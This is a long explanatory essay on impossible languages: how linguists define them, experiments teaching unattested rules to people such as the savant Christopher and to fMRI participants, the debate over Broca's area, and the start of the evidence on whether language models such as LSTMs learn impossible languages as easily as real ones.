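# Impossible languages and human grammar: what unattested word orders imply for testing language models

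## What makes a grammatical rule impossible

An impossible language, in linguistics, is one that no child could acquire as a native language, however much of it the child heard. Linguists therefore have to invent examples, usually by changing a single rule of a real language. The new rule can be very simple, such as "put the negation after the third word". Children master rules that look far more complicated, yet linguists have found no rule like this in any language they have described, out of some six to eight thousand in the world. Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro, a linguist who has taught such rules to adults in experiments, take this absence as evidence about how the human mind works. Since 2020, researchers have also trained language models on impossible languages to test whether the models, like people, have more trouble learning them than real ones.

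The results conflict, partly because researchers mean different things by "impossible". The English yes-no question is the usual starting point for distinguishing those meanings.

### Why counting fails for English questions

English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into the question "Will the dog bark?" by moving "will" to the front. That looks like a rule for moving the third word. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, the linguist Tim Hunter (2024) goes through the simple rules of this sort and finds a counterexample to each, following an argument that Chomsky was already making in 1971.

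| Rule | Sentence | What the rule produces |
|---|---|---|
| Move the third word | The dog in the corner will bark | In the dog the corner will bark? |
| Move the first "will" | The dog that will chase the cat will bark | Will the dog that chase the cat will bark? |
| Move the last "will" | The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark | Will the dog in the corner will chase the dog that bark? |

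English speakers ask "Will the dog in the corner bark?", "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?" and "Will the dog in the corner chase the dog that will bark?" To form the second question, they move the last "will" in "The dog that will chase the cat will bark." To form the third, they move the first "will" in "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark." A rule that always moves the first "will", the last "will" or the word in a fixed position therefore cannot produce all three questions.

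A rule that works has to refer to constituents. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as one unit in a sentence. For example, "it" can replace the whole of "the dog that will chase the cat", leaving "It will bark". The rule divides the sentence into its subject and the rest, then moves the auxiliary verb that belongs directly to the rest. In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", the first "will" is inside the subject, so the rule does not move it. In "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark", the second "will" is inside a smaller constituent, "the dog that will bark", so the rule does not move that one either.

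A rule of this kind, which refers to constituents and how they nest, is a structure-based rule. A count-based rule refers to positions in the string of words, such as the third word or the last "will". English verb agreement, like question formation, is structure-based. In "The gift from the men wins" the verb agrees with the second word, and in "The men's gift wins" it agrees with the third, because "gift" is the main noun of the subject in both. Hunter holds that natural languages are full of patterns that have a structure-based description but no count-based one, and that the reverse is unheard of. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, say that no language has a rule that requires counting past two. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues (2015), in *Structures, Not Strings*, a review that Chomsky co-wrote, find it puzzling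 that rules rely on structure, since linear order is present in the signal and much simpler to compute.

### Attested, rare and impossible

A pattern is attested if linguists have documented it in some human language and unattested if they have not. Calling a pattern unattested leaves open why no one has documented it. *Anything Goes?* (2025), a study of models trained on many real and altered languages, reserves "impossible" for shuffled and reversed word orders. It calls certain missing orders within the noun phrase merely "unattested" and notes that a missing language may still be learnable.

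Rare word orders differ from impossible ones because people do acquire them. Most languages are fairly consistent about where they put the head of a phrase, the word that gives the phrase its type. English puts verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns ("eat fish", "in Rome"), while Japanese puts verbs after their objects and postpositions after their nouns. Linguists call such orders harmonic. Languages that mix the two patterns are unusual, and researchers often call them "typologically implausible", but they have native speakers, so Xu and colleagues separate them from impossible languages.

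Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* that "impossible" has no agreed definition. They instead place examples on a continuum, from random shuffles of English words to rules that count words. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early experiment on a human learner in which a construction counted as impossible if it broke a principle of the grammatical theory of the day or if no known language had it. That definition is too broad, because it makes every unattested construction impossible, and what counts as impossible changes whenever the theory does. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, use a stricter definition, under which an impossible language must violate innate biases that are specifically linguistic, but this assumes an explanation for why the language is impossible.

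Hunter's version seems the most useful. It defines a human language as possible if a typically developing child can acquire it, and impossible otherwise. This definition concerns the learner but leaves open what in the learner makes a language possible or impossible to acquire. It is also consistent with the fact that adults can learn count-based rules in a laboratory. Hunter expects some success there, since adults may solve the task as they would a puzzle, using mental faculties other than the ones children use for language.

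### Four reasons a pattern may be missing

Suppose linguists agree that no known language has some rule. There are at least four explanations.

One reason a word order may be unattested is accident and shared history. Languages descend from one another and borrow from their neighbours, so a few thousand of them amount to far fewer independent trials. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, give migration and contact as examples of outside forces that shape the record of attested languages. If the only peoples who used a certain word order had died out before anyone recorded their languages, that order would be unattested today, and we could learn nothing about the mind from its absence.

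Another is pressure from communication and processing. A language might be easy to learn but hard to use because its sentences are ambiguous, too long, or taxing on memory. Speakers would then drift away from it. Ziv and colleagues imagine a version of English in which every sentence is said four times. A child could presumably learn it quickly, but speakers have no reason to tolerate the repetition. Kallini and colleagues cite work that derives several common word-order tendencies from a balance between complexity and ambiguity, without appealing to learning.

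There are also limits on learning in general. People seem to prefer simple hypotheses in many areas of thought, and a harmonic grammar is simpler than a mixed one because one rule, "heads first", covers both verbs and prepositions. Xu and colleagues describe how a mild preference could shape whole languages. As children reanalyse what they hear, they lean towards grammars that are easier to learn, and over generations those grammars become common. *Population-level variation in word and morpheme order* (Culbertson, 2023) uses experiments with small artificial languages to connect individuals' biases with trends across languages in this way.

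Finally, the limit may be specific to language. People may have mental machinery for acquiring grammar that cannot represent certain rules at all. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition usually explain the absence of count-based rules this way. Hunter stresses that this explanation differs from saying that count-based languages died out, because it implies that no child would ever develop one.

If a pattern is unattested by accident or because it makes communication harder, a child who grew up hearing it would learn it normally. The child would struggle if the cause were a limit on learning, whether general or specific to language. A learning experiment can therefore separate the first two explanations from the last two, at least in principle. It cannot by itself tell a general limit from a linguistic one, since a human learner would have both. This is one reason to test a learner that nobody designed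 around grammar.

### Inductive bias and universal grammar

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so the examples alone don't determine which rule a learner adopts. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) illustrate this with someone pointing at a blue triangle and calling it a "blick". A learner could conclude that "blick" means a triangle or a blue thing, depending on whether it attends to shape or colour. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Every learner has one, and the term covers biases of any origin.

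Children learning English questions face the same problem. "Will the dog bark?" fits both "move the first auxiliary" and the structure-based rule. Only sentences such as the one about the dog that will chase the cat distinguish the two. Chomsky argued that children must be born with a bias towards structure, because they rarely hear such sentences and yet all arrive at the structure-based rule. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) reports that experiments support the claim that children arrive at this rule, but other linguists dispute how rare the sentences are.

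McCoy and colleagues gave neural networks the same problem a child faces. They trained the networks on questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. Most of the networks that could do the task moved the first auxiliary. The choice also depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. For one design, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples raised the share of structure-based answers from 17% to 90%. Only networks that received the correct sentence structure as part of their input preferred the structure-based rule on both of the study's tasks. DuSell and Cotterell later got a structural preference from plain sentences by adding a stack, a memory that releases the most recently stored item first, which suits it to tracking nested constituents. In one case their network produced the whole question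 correctly 32% of the time, where earlier networks typically scored zero. A fairly modest change to the learner can evidently produce a structural bias, though these were small artificial tasks and 32% is far below a child's performance.

Universal grammar is the more specific hypothesis that people are born with constraints on what a human grammar can be. Everaert and colleagues define it as the theory of the genetic component of the human capacity for language, and they take the innate structures to be specific to language. Linguists disagree about whether it exists. Some doubt that there are many universals to explain, because languages are so diverse. Even the embedding of phrases inside phrases, often proposed as a universal, has a disputed counterexample. Others accept that children favour structure but attribute this to a preference for simplicity, to statistical patterns in speech,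 or to an understanding of what sentences mean. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that the success of language models leaves room for innate biases but counts against the idea that they must be narrowly linguistic and absolute.

### What a language model learns, and how to measure it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The connections in the network start with random strengths, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the connections slightly to make that token more probable next time. This is repeated over a very large amount of text, without anyone telling the model what a noun or a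 constituent is.

The standard measure of a prediction is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

The unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Perplexity turns the average over a text into a single number:

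perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token)

If a model gives the four tokens of "The dog will bark" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The mean is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity reflects every token in a text, so it can hide a model's difficulty with one rule. Suppose a 40-token sentence has a mean surprisal of 2 bits, but a model that hasn't learned where a certain marker goes assigns 4 extra bits to that one token. The mean rises from 2 to 2.1 bits and the perplexity from 4 to about 4.3. If the sentence were four tokens long, the perplexity would double to 8. Researchers who care about a particular rule therefore also look at surprisal on the tokens that the rule governs.

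### The logic of the test

The ideal experiment would raise some children on a possible language and others on an impossible one, which Kallini and Potts call "deeply unethical". Adults can volunteer, but their native language affects how they learn the next one, and a laboratory gives them only a small sample of the new language. With a language model, a researcher can choose all of its training data.

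Researchers start with a large body of real text, such as English, and apply a fixed change to every sentence, such as a reordering. The altered language keeps most of the richness of English, which a language invented from scratch would lack. The researchers then train one copy of an untrained model on the altered language and another copy on a control language, and compare how quickly each improves on sentences it has not seen and how good it eventually gets. Chomsky and others predict that language models will do equally well on both.

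The control should differ from the altered language only in the rule being tested. Ziv and colleagues, for instance, build one altered language by inserting a marker at a random point in each sentence and reversing all the words after it. Their control has the marker in the same place but leaves the words in order. Ordinary English would be a poor control because the marker is unpredictable and raises perplexity even without the reversal.

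The alteration should also be reversible, so that a reader who knows the rule can always recover the original sentence. The altered text then holds exactly as much information as the original, and a perfect predictor would predict both equally well. Any difference in perplexity therefore comes from the learner. A random shuffle destroys information, so its perplexity would be higher for any learner.

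If the model does worse on the altered language under these conditions, it has an inductive bias against the rule, and if it does equally well, it has no such bias that the measure can detect. Applying either result to people requires a linking hypothesis, a stated assumption that connects a measurement on a model with a fact about human learning. Kallini and Potts discuss one about memory. Many current models in effect remember long stretches of text perfectly, and people do not. In human languages, words that predict each other tend to stand close together, which is called information locality. If limited memory is part of the reason, then a model with a weaker memory should learn languages that scatter related words less well, and its biases should move closer to ours.

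## People taught rules that no language has

Researchers taught impossible languages to people long before anyone trained a model on one. The learners were adults who already spoke at least one real language. These experiments are the main direct evidence that people handle impossible rules differently from real ones, and both sides of the argument about language models cite them. There are only a few such experiments, and most are small.

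### Christopher and Epun

*Learning the impossible* (Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla, 1993) describes a learner named Christopher. At 31 he lived in an institution because he could not look after himself, but he could translate passages aloud into English from about sixteen languages, fluently though with mistakes. He scored between 40 and 75 on tests of non-verbal intelligence, where the population average is 100. His verbal scores, 89 to 102, were normal. *The Signs of a Savant* (Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues) adds that a brain scan in 1993 showed moderate cerebral atrophy.

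Christopher offered a way to test the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that the mind contains specialised modules, including one for language, alongside a general system for reasoning. His language module seemed intact or even enhanced, while his reasoning system seemed damaged. Ordinary adults can treat a rule that their language module cannot handle as a puzzle and reason it out, but Christopher was much less able to do this. Smith and colleagues therefore predicted that he would find possible rules easy and impossible rules very hard, even those that looked simple.

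They began with Berber, a North African language that was new to him. Within minutes he could supply a masculine verb form after seeing only two relevant examples. Then they gave him Epun, a language they had invented, and told him that a few people in Nigeria spoke it. He worked through written lessons about once a month, translating sentences in both directions. Four first-year linguistics students also studied Epun as a comparison group.

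Most of Epun's grammar is ordinary. Verbs take a prefix for the past or future and an ending that matches the subject, nouns take endings for subject and object, and the basic order is subject, verb, object. Christopher had learned this system after two lessons, and he liked the language enough to insist on speaking it. Later lessons added rules that no known language has.

| Rule in Epun | Christopher | The four students |
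|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tense, agreement and case endings | Learned it, with scattered errors | Learned it |
| Negation: put the verb before the subject, with no word for "not" | More than half wrong at first; improved with long exposure | No errors |
| Past tense: put the object first | All six transitive sentences wrong at first; all seven past-tense sentences wrong a lesson later | Three learned it; one made many errors |
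| Agreement: "she and I" takes the verb ending for "they", "he and I" the ending for "you" | Learned the "she and I" case; used "they" for "he and I" as well | One learned it; three used the ending for "we" |
| Emphasis: attach *nog* to the third word | Failed | All failed |

Only the emphasis rule involves counting words. In the Epun for "The man did go yesterday", the third word is the verb, so *nog* attaches to it, giving "Fa zaddil-in ha-bol-u-nog guv". In "Lodon did go yesterday", the third word is "yesterday", so *nog* attaches there instead, giving "Lodon-in ha-bol-u guv-nog". Christopher usually put *nog* on the verb or left it out. The students admitted that the rule baffled them. They had tried a series of linguistically sensible hypotheses about the kind of word or phrase that *nog* went with, but none of them had thought to count words.

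Four students of grammar failed to work out a rule that can be stated in six words. Smith and colleagues suspect that people with less training in linguistics might have done better, because they would have been readier to try a purely logical rule. The exercise sheet also gave the negation and past-tense rules outright ("if the verb precedes the subject, the sentence is negative"), whereas learners had to work out *nog* from examples. The students' failure is therefore better evidence of which rules adults think to try than of which rules they can learn.

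Christopher's results only partly match what Smith and colleagues predicted. He had far more trouble than the students with negation and the past tense, as expected, but he also had persistent trouble with Epun's auxiliary verbs, which are possible in human languages and were modelled on English. His agreement results contradict the prediction. He learned the strange ending for "she and I" and extended it to "he and I", which produced a second unattested rule, tidier than the one in the lessons. Three of the students, despite their stronger general reasoning, used the form for "we", as speakers of real languages do. Smith and colleagues attribute his result to an unusual sensitivity to word endings, which seems plausible. Still, a gifted language learner with poor general reasoning absorbed part of a supposedly impossible rule more readily than most of the students did.

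The negation and past-tense rules refer to subjects, verbs and objects, so they are not count-based. They were classed as impossible only under the broad definition tied to the grammatical theory of the day, and Smith and colleagues warned that such judgements could change. With one unusual man and four students, they also had too few people for any statistical comparison.

### Real and invented Italian

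Ten years later, Andrea Moro and others took up the question with brain scans. In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (Musso, Moro and colleagues, 2003), they taught native German speakers some rules of Italian or Japanese. They scanned the learners with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of where the brain is more active. They focused on Broca's area, a region low in the left frontal lobe that neurologists have long connected with grammar, partly because people with damage there often have trouble with sentence structure.

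Twelve people learned Italian and eleven learned Japanese, and the researchers analysed eight from each group. Every participant learned three real rules and three invented ones, with the same vocabulary for both. The real rules differed from German. For instance, German puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause ("that Paolo the pear eats"), and Italian keeps it before the object. The invented rules for Italian worked like this:

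| Invented rule | Ordinary Italian | Under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Put "no" after the third word | Paolo non mangia la pera (Paolo does not eat the pear) | Paolo mangia la no pera |
| Form a question by reversing the sentence | Paolo mangia la pera? (Does Paolo eat the pear?) | Pera la mangia Paolo? |
| Make the article agree with the last noun | Un bambino mangia una pera (A boy eats a pear) | Una bambino mangia una pera |

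In the last example, "bambino" is masculine and should take "un", but the rule puts "una" before it because the final noun, "pera", is feminine. All three rules work on the string of words and ignore constituents.

The participants had to judge whether sentences followed the rules. By the end they were good at this for both kinds of rule:

| | Real rules | Invented rules |
|---|---|---|
| Italian: final accuracy | 97% | 91.6% |
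| Japanese: final accuracy | 97% | 94% |
| Italian: correlation of accuracy with activity in Broca's area | 0.66 | −0.50 |
| Japanese: correlation of accuracy with activity in Broca's area | 0.47 | −0.32 |

Guessing on a yes-or-no judgement would give about 50%, so these people had clearly learned rules that no language has. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* uses the similar scores on real and invented rules in the argument over language models. But participants made two to three times as many errors with the invented rules (8.4% against 3% for Italian, and 6% against 3% for Japanese). They were also faster to judge sentences that used real rules, according to Languages of the World's *Is There a Language-Area of the Brain?* (2015), a linguist's summary of Moro's account. That summary overstates the contrast, however. It reports that different people learned the two sets of rules and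 that extra practice did little for the invented set, but the same people learned both sets and improved on both.

In both languages, the researchers found that activity in Broca's area rose over time as people learned the real rules but did not rise for the invented ones. Higher accuracy went with more activity in Broca's area for the real rules and less for the invented ones.

The same pattern in two unrelated languages is more convincing than either result alone. But each study had only eight people, so one or two of them could shift the correlations a good deal. With eight independent data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the conventional 5% level, and none of these four does. Measuring the same people repeatedly adds data points, but they aren't independent. The invented rules were also slightly harder, and a difference in difficulty alone can produce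 a difference in brain activity.

### Nonsense words and patterns without words

An experiment from the year before had removed the difference in difficulty. Tettamanti, Alkadhi, Moro and colleagues (2002), in *Neural correlates for the acquisition of natural language syntax*, scanned the brains of fourteen Italians as they learned new rules for their own language. The researchers replaced the roots of nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, so that meaning could not affect the results, but kept the Italian endings and small grammatical words. An ordinary sentence became "molte tille bilbavano il daffio", roughly "many tilles bilbed the daffio". Tettamanti and Weniger (2003) describe the experiment more fully in *The acquisition of natural language syntax*.

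Two of the new rules resembled rules that real languages have. One put the article directly after its noun, which gives "molte tille bilbavano daffio il", and Romanian does something similar. The other put the auxiliary directly after the main verb, as German does in subordinate clauses. The remaining two were based on counting words, so articles had to follow the second word of the sentence ("molte tille il bilbavano daffio") and auxiliaries had to follow the third. Nobody told the participants the rules. They alternated between reading correct sentences and picking out the sentences that obeyed the rule.

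They learned both kinds, with no significant difference in speed or accuracy. Oddly, they managed the count-based rules although the linguistics students in the Epun study did not. One likely reason is that each participant had practised on other rules of both kinds before entering the scanner, so they may already have known that a rule could depend on counting. Still, adults can evidently find a count-based rule without being told it.

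Brain activity again differed between the two kinds of rule. Learning either kind engaged a network on both sides of the brain that Tettamanti and Weniger connect with memory and learning in general. The rules that followed real grammar also engaged Brodmann area 44, the rear part of Broca's area, and other regions on the left, while the count-based rules engaged frontal and parietal regions on the right. Activity in area 44 rose more steeply over time for the natural rules. It was also higher in the participants who applied the natural rules most accurately, but not in those who were best at the count-based rules.

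This is better evidence than the 2003 result in one respect, since the two kinds of rule were equally hard. But for the main comparisons the researchers used a fixed-effects analysis, which describes the fourteen people in the scanner and does not support a claim about people in general. For the changes over time they used a method that does generalise, but with a lenient threshold of p < 0.01, uncorrected for the many places in the brain they tested.

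The design is also limited in a subtler way, because "Put the article after its noun" requires the learner to recognise nouns but does not require any nesting of constituents. The experiment therefore compared rules about *kinds* of word with rules about *numbered positions*. That difference is real, and count-based rules are unattested, but it is not quite the same as the distinction in the English question examples, where a learner has to know which phrase is inside which.

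Some of the same researchers then tested whether the effect was specific to language. In *Syntax without language* (Tettamanti, Rotondi and colleagues, 2009), sixteen Italians learned rules about visual and spatial patterns that contained no words. In some patterns one element had to appear at a fixed distance from another, like a word that must come third, while in others the distance could vary. As with sentences, Brodmann area 44 was active when people learned the variable patterns but not the fixed ones. Tettamanti and colleagues concluded that a single "grammar without words" serves several mental abilities.

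This result adds to the evidence for Moro's view that the brain distinguishes rigid rules from flexible ones, with new people and very different materials. But if the distinction also applies to shapes on a screen, it does not look like a limit specific to language, which weakens his case. Tettamanti and Weniger had allowed for this possibility in 2003, writing that the network might also serve other tasks that require hierarchical processing.

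### Moro's conclusion

In two books, *The Boundaries of Babel* and *Impossible Languages* (2016), Moro concludes from these experiments that the limits on human grammar come from the way the brain is built. He argues that if count-based rules were missing from the world's languages only because of history or convention, the brain should treat such a rule like any other new rule of grammar. The scans suggest that it does not. Of the four explanations for a missing pattern, his conclusion would rule out accident and pressure from communication, and favour a limit in the learner.

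The definition that goes with this conclusion, as reported in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, is narrow. It counts a language as impossible if fixed positions in the string can determine which words depend on each other. This covers Epun's *nog* and the invented Italian rules, but not Epun's negation or past tense, which Smith and colleagues had also called impossible. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) accepts that no natural language has count-based dependencies but argues that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. It also calls the evidence from people "much narrower" than the role it often plays in debate, since it concerns what happens in the language network while people process particular structures.

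Moro's allies state the finding more strongly in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), which cites the 2002 and 2003 experiments as converging evidence that impossible languages, and only those, cause a "selective inhibition" of a network that includes Broca's area. "Inhibition" is a strong word for what the scans measured. The 2002 comparison shows only that area 44 became relatively more active for natural rules, not whether anything suppressed it during counting. The 2003 results come closer to showing inhibition, since activity fell as accuracy with the invented rules rose. But Tettamanti and Weniger point out that we would normally expect activity in these regions to fall as people master a rule, because practised language processing takes less effort. To explain the rise for natural rules, they suggest that their participants had not had time to make the rules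 automatic and still had to parse each sentence carefully.

That explanation leads to a more mundane reading of the whole contrast, in which Broca's area might be more active for natural rules because they demand more working memory, even if nothing in the brain is reserved for possible languages. Working memory is the ability to hold words in mind for a few seconds. Parsing a sentence carefully requires it, and Tettamanti and Weniger note that the same part of Broca's area supports working memory for words. A learner who puts an article after its noun must identify the noun and connect the two, while one who puts it after the second word only has to count to two.

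### What else activates Broca's area

Moro's interpretation depends on what activity in Broca's area means. In *Does Broca's play by the rules?*, a commentary on the 2003 study, Marcus, Vouloumanos and Sag (2003) asked whether the area could be the neural basis of universal grammar. If it responded only to rules that a human grammar could contain, its activity would be a good marker of whether a learner was treating something as language. Much of the later work shows that it responds to much more than such rules.

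Petersson, Folia and Hagoort (2012), in *What artificial grammar learning reveals about the neurobiology of syntax*, provide the most direct challenge. They showed 32 Dutch students strings of letters produced by a finite-state grammar, a set of rules in which the options for the next letter depend only on the current state and not on nested groups. In this grammar, a string begins with M, continues with any number of S's and then has a V. After the V it can stop, add one more S and stop, or go on through R and X. MSSVS and MSVRXVS are both correct strings.

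Over five days the students memorised and retyped 100 correct strings, without knowing that the strings followed rules. The researchers then told them that there were complex rules and asked them to judge by gut feeling whether new strings followed them. They were right 73% of the time, well above chance. Broca's area was active when they judged correct strings, and more active when a string broke the rules. The same students had also read Dutch sentences in the scanner, some of them ungrammatical, and in every student the responses to the two tasks overlapped in or near Broca's area. Petersson and colleagues conclude that the region processes structured sequences in general, and that its activity does not depend on nested structure.

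Other evidence supports this. *Advancing Our Understanding of the Link between Statistical Learning and Language Acquisition* lists studies in which Broca's area was active as people learned sequences of movements, and others in which electrical or magnetic stimulation of it affected how people learned artificial grammars. The stimulation results suggest that the area contributes to the learning, rather than only being active during it. *Elucidating a statistical learning brain network*, a meta-analysis of imaging studies of artificial and foreign grammars, finds that the left inferior frontal gyrus, the fold of cortex that contains Broca's area, was active in both. It was active for items that broke the rules as well as those that followed them, so the region may also help to process items that do not fit.

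Defenders of a special role for Broca's area can point to the neuroscientist Angela Friederici and colleagues, who reported that simple and nested sequences engage different areas of the left frontal cortex, with Brodmann area 44 serving the nested ones. Petersson and colleagues reply that the locations in those studies vary by around 13 millimetres and fall inside the region that letter strings activated in Petersson's own work. They add that some of Friederici's group later acknowledged that the difference might reflect working memory load. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, a review, is closer to Friederici's position. It surveys several theories of what Broca's area does and notes that all of them require more computational power than a finite-state grammar provides.

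Another answer is that the method could activate Broca's area whatever the rules were. *Implicit learning of purely non-linguistic sequences* argues that letters are themselves linguistic, and that asking people whether a string is "grammatical" invites them to treat it as language. That study therefore used sequences of faces. The objection has some force against Petersson and colleagues, whose students read letters, but much less against the 2009 experiment, in which Tettamanti and colleagues used visual patterns and still found activity in area 44.

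Hierarchy outside language does not always activate Broca's area. In *Mathematical Logic in the Human Brain*, people read formulae that were either hierarchical or flat lists of symbols. The hierarchical formulae produced more activity in the left frontal cortex, but outside the anatomical boundaries of Broca's area. *Language Universals Engage Broca's Area* (Berent, Pan and colleagues, 2014) found that the area's response changed step by step from types of syllable that languages generally favour, such as "blif", through "bnif" and "bdif", to types they avoid, such as "lbif". A general sequence processor might also respond this way if some sequences of sounds are harder than others, so the result fits both views.

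The letter-string experiment weakens Moro's claim less than it first appears to, because its grammar has no count-based rules. Any number of S's can come between the M and the V, so the distance between those two letters varies. In the terms of the 2009 paper, this is a flexible pattern, the kind that should engage area 44. The experiment does undermine the idea that activity in Broca's area shows a learner is building constituents, since these strings have none. But it doesn't contradict the narrower finding, from three small experiments, that flexible rules engaged the area and rigid ones engaged it less or not at all. Whether that finding is evidence for universal grammar depends on whether a preference for flexible patterns counts as part of grammar when it also appears in vision.

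### Larger studies, and the missing children

The three experiments also come from overlapping teams, and no outside group seems to have repeated the 2003 study with more people. Researchers now scan much larger groups. In *Developmental changes in brain activation during novel grammar learning in 8-25-year-olds*, Menks, Ekerdt and colleagues (2024) had 165 Dutch speakers learn a new grammar without instruction, about twenty times as many people as in each of the 2003 analyses. In *Limited but specific engagement of the mature language network*, Schneider, Scott and colleagues (2024) report that the adult language network plays a limited part in learning statistical patterns in speech-like material. Neither study compared possible rules with impossible ones, though a comparison on this scale would now be quite feasible.

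Menks and colleagues also found that the adults learned better than the children. Children usually end up far better than adults at a language they grow up with, so this result makes it hard to infer native acquisition from a laboratory task. Studying a small set of sentences for an hour or a week seems to draw on abilities that improve with age, and those may well be the general reasoning abilities that Smith and colleagues wanted to exclude by working with Christopher. The participants' native languages matter too. A German speaker learning Italian already knows what a subject and an article are, and has spent decades using a grammar that does not count words.

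*Large language models are not about natural language* states that children are incapable of acquiring patterns based on linear order. The brain scans cannot support this claim, since everyone scanned was an adult and the adults learned the patterns. The support has to come mainly from the absence of such rules in the world's languages and from the way children form questions. Children's questions show that they choose a structure-based rule when the sentences they have heard fit both that rule and one based on linear order. They do not show what a child would do if every sentence it heard followed a count-based rule and no structure-based rule fit. A bias strong enough to guide the choice in the first case might or might not prevent learning in the second.

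## The claim that language models learn anything, and its first test

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) extended the argument about impossible languages from people to chatbots in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay. They wrote that people are born with a universal grammar that restricts which languages they can learn, whereas ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Nine days earlier, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Noam Chomsky on Language, Left Libertarianism, and Progress* (2023), Chomsky had said that this property "can't be modified". According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), the objection is that language models are irrelevant to linguistics because they learn too well.

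Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023) wrote in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains*, a short piece in the neuroscience journal *Cortex*, that language models have no equivalent of the languages that are impossible for humans. A year later, Johan Bolhuis, Stephen Crain, Sandiway Fong and Moro claimed in a letter to *Nature* that the models can produce impossible languages "just as well as (if not better than)" natural ones.

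These claims are not quite the same. "Equal facility" is about learning, and researchers can test it by training models on both kinds of language. The *Nature* letter is about what models produce. The *Cortex* piece also says that the distinction between possible and impossible languages "cannot be formulated by definition" for a language model, and it is hard to see what experiment could test this. Manova, in *A reply to Moro et alia's claim*, complained that neither the *Cortex* piece nor the *Nature* letter named a model that had produced an impossible language. She doubted that anyone would spend millions of dollars training a model to generate something useless.

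### From behaviour to conclusion

All these writers claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. They conclude from this that the models are no guide to human language.

Getting from one to the other requires a further premise, which Hunter states. One goal of linguistics is to describe a device that can acquire all the languages a child can and no others. A language model could be that device only if it struggled with impossible languages. A learner that acquires everything would be like a theory of planetary motion that fits any orbit and so cannot explain why the planets follow the orbits they do.

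Given this premise, if language models learned possible and impossible languages equally well, they could not serve as a theory of what sets human languages apart. Linguists could still learn from them, though. If a model learned the structure-based rule for English questions from plain text, that would bear on whether children need an innate bias to find the rule, no matter how many impossible languages the model could also learn. *Large language models are not about natural language* therefore goes too far when it denies that models can inform the study of human language "in any meaningful way".

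Refuting the behavioural claim wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model might have trouble with a count-based rule due to some quirk of its memory that people don't share. Since 2025 the debate has largely been about what such results mean, but in 2023 there was hardly any evidence on the behavioural claim.

### The 2020 experiment

The "equal facility" sentence in the *New York Times* essay linked to a single paper, *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020), in which Mitchell and Bowers trained a neural network on three altered versions of English. Kallini and colleagues report that this is the only experiment that Chomsky, Moro or their co-authors cite for the claim.

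The claim extends an older argument. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised a neural network model of the English past tense, arguing that it could just as easily have learned to form the past tense by reversing the verb, which no language does. Twenty years later Fong, who later signed the *Nature* letter, and Robert Berwick tested a statistical parser, a program that works out sentence structure. They reversed the order of verbs and their complements in every second sentence of its training text, and its accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that its ability was not human-like.

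Mitchell and Bowers used a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a fixed number of values as its memory. After each word, it combines that word with the current memory to update the memory, then uses the result to predict the next word. Information about the start of a sentence must therefore remain in memory through every later update to affect a prediction. Their version, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), has extra memory cells, with gates that control what the cells store, discard and pass on. The design includes nothing specific to constituents. Mitchell and Bowers took the design and the training data, about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, from an earlier study by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, and trained the network on the full text 40 times.

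The test was on subject-verb agreement. The network receives the words before a verb, such as "the dog", and gives a score to each possible next word. If the real sentence continues with "barks", the network is right when "barks" scores higher than "bark". Random guessing would be right half the time.

Mitchell and Bowers altered each sentence by placing a marker at a random point and changing what came after it. In the examples, # stands for the marker.

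| Training text | Example | Agreement accuracy (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3% (± 2.5) |
| Reversed: the words after the marker run backwards | The man whose dog # apples likes barks | 79.3% (± 1.6) |
| Repeated: one random word appears 23 times, then the sentence resumes | The dog # bark bark … bark barks | 73.2% (± 4.6) |
| Shuffled vocabulary: a fixed code replaces each word after the marker with another | The man whose dog # and copy Simpson | 75.6% (± 1.7) |

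In the test sentences, the marker always came just before the verb, so the subject and verb were on opposite sides of it. For the reversed text, the network had to score "barks" above "bark" after "The man whose dog # apples likes". For the repeated text, Mitchell and Bowers used the wrong form of the verb as the repeated word, so the network had to detect that the run of 23 was over and still keep track of "dog" being singular. In the shuffled text, "and" stood for "barks", so the network had to score "and" above the word that stood for "bark".

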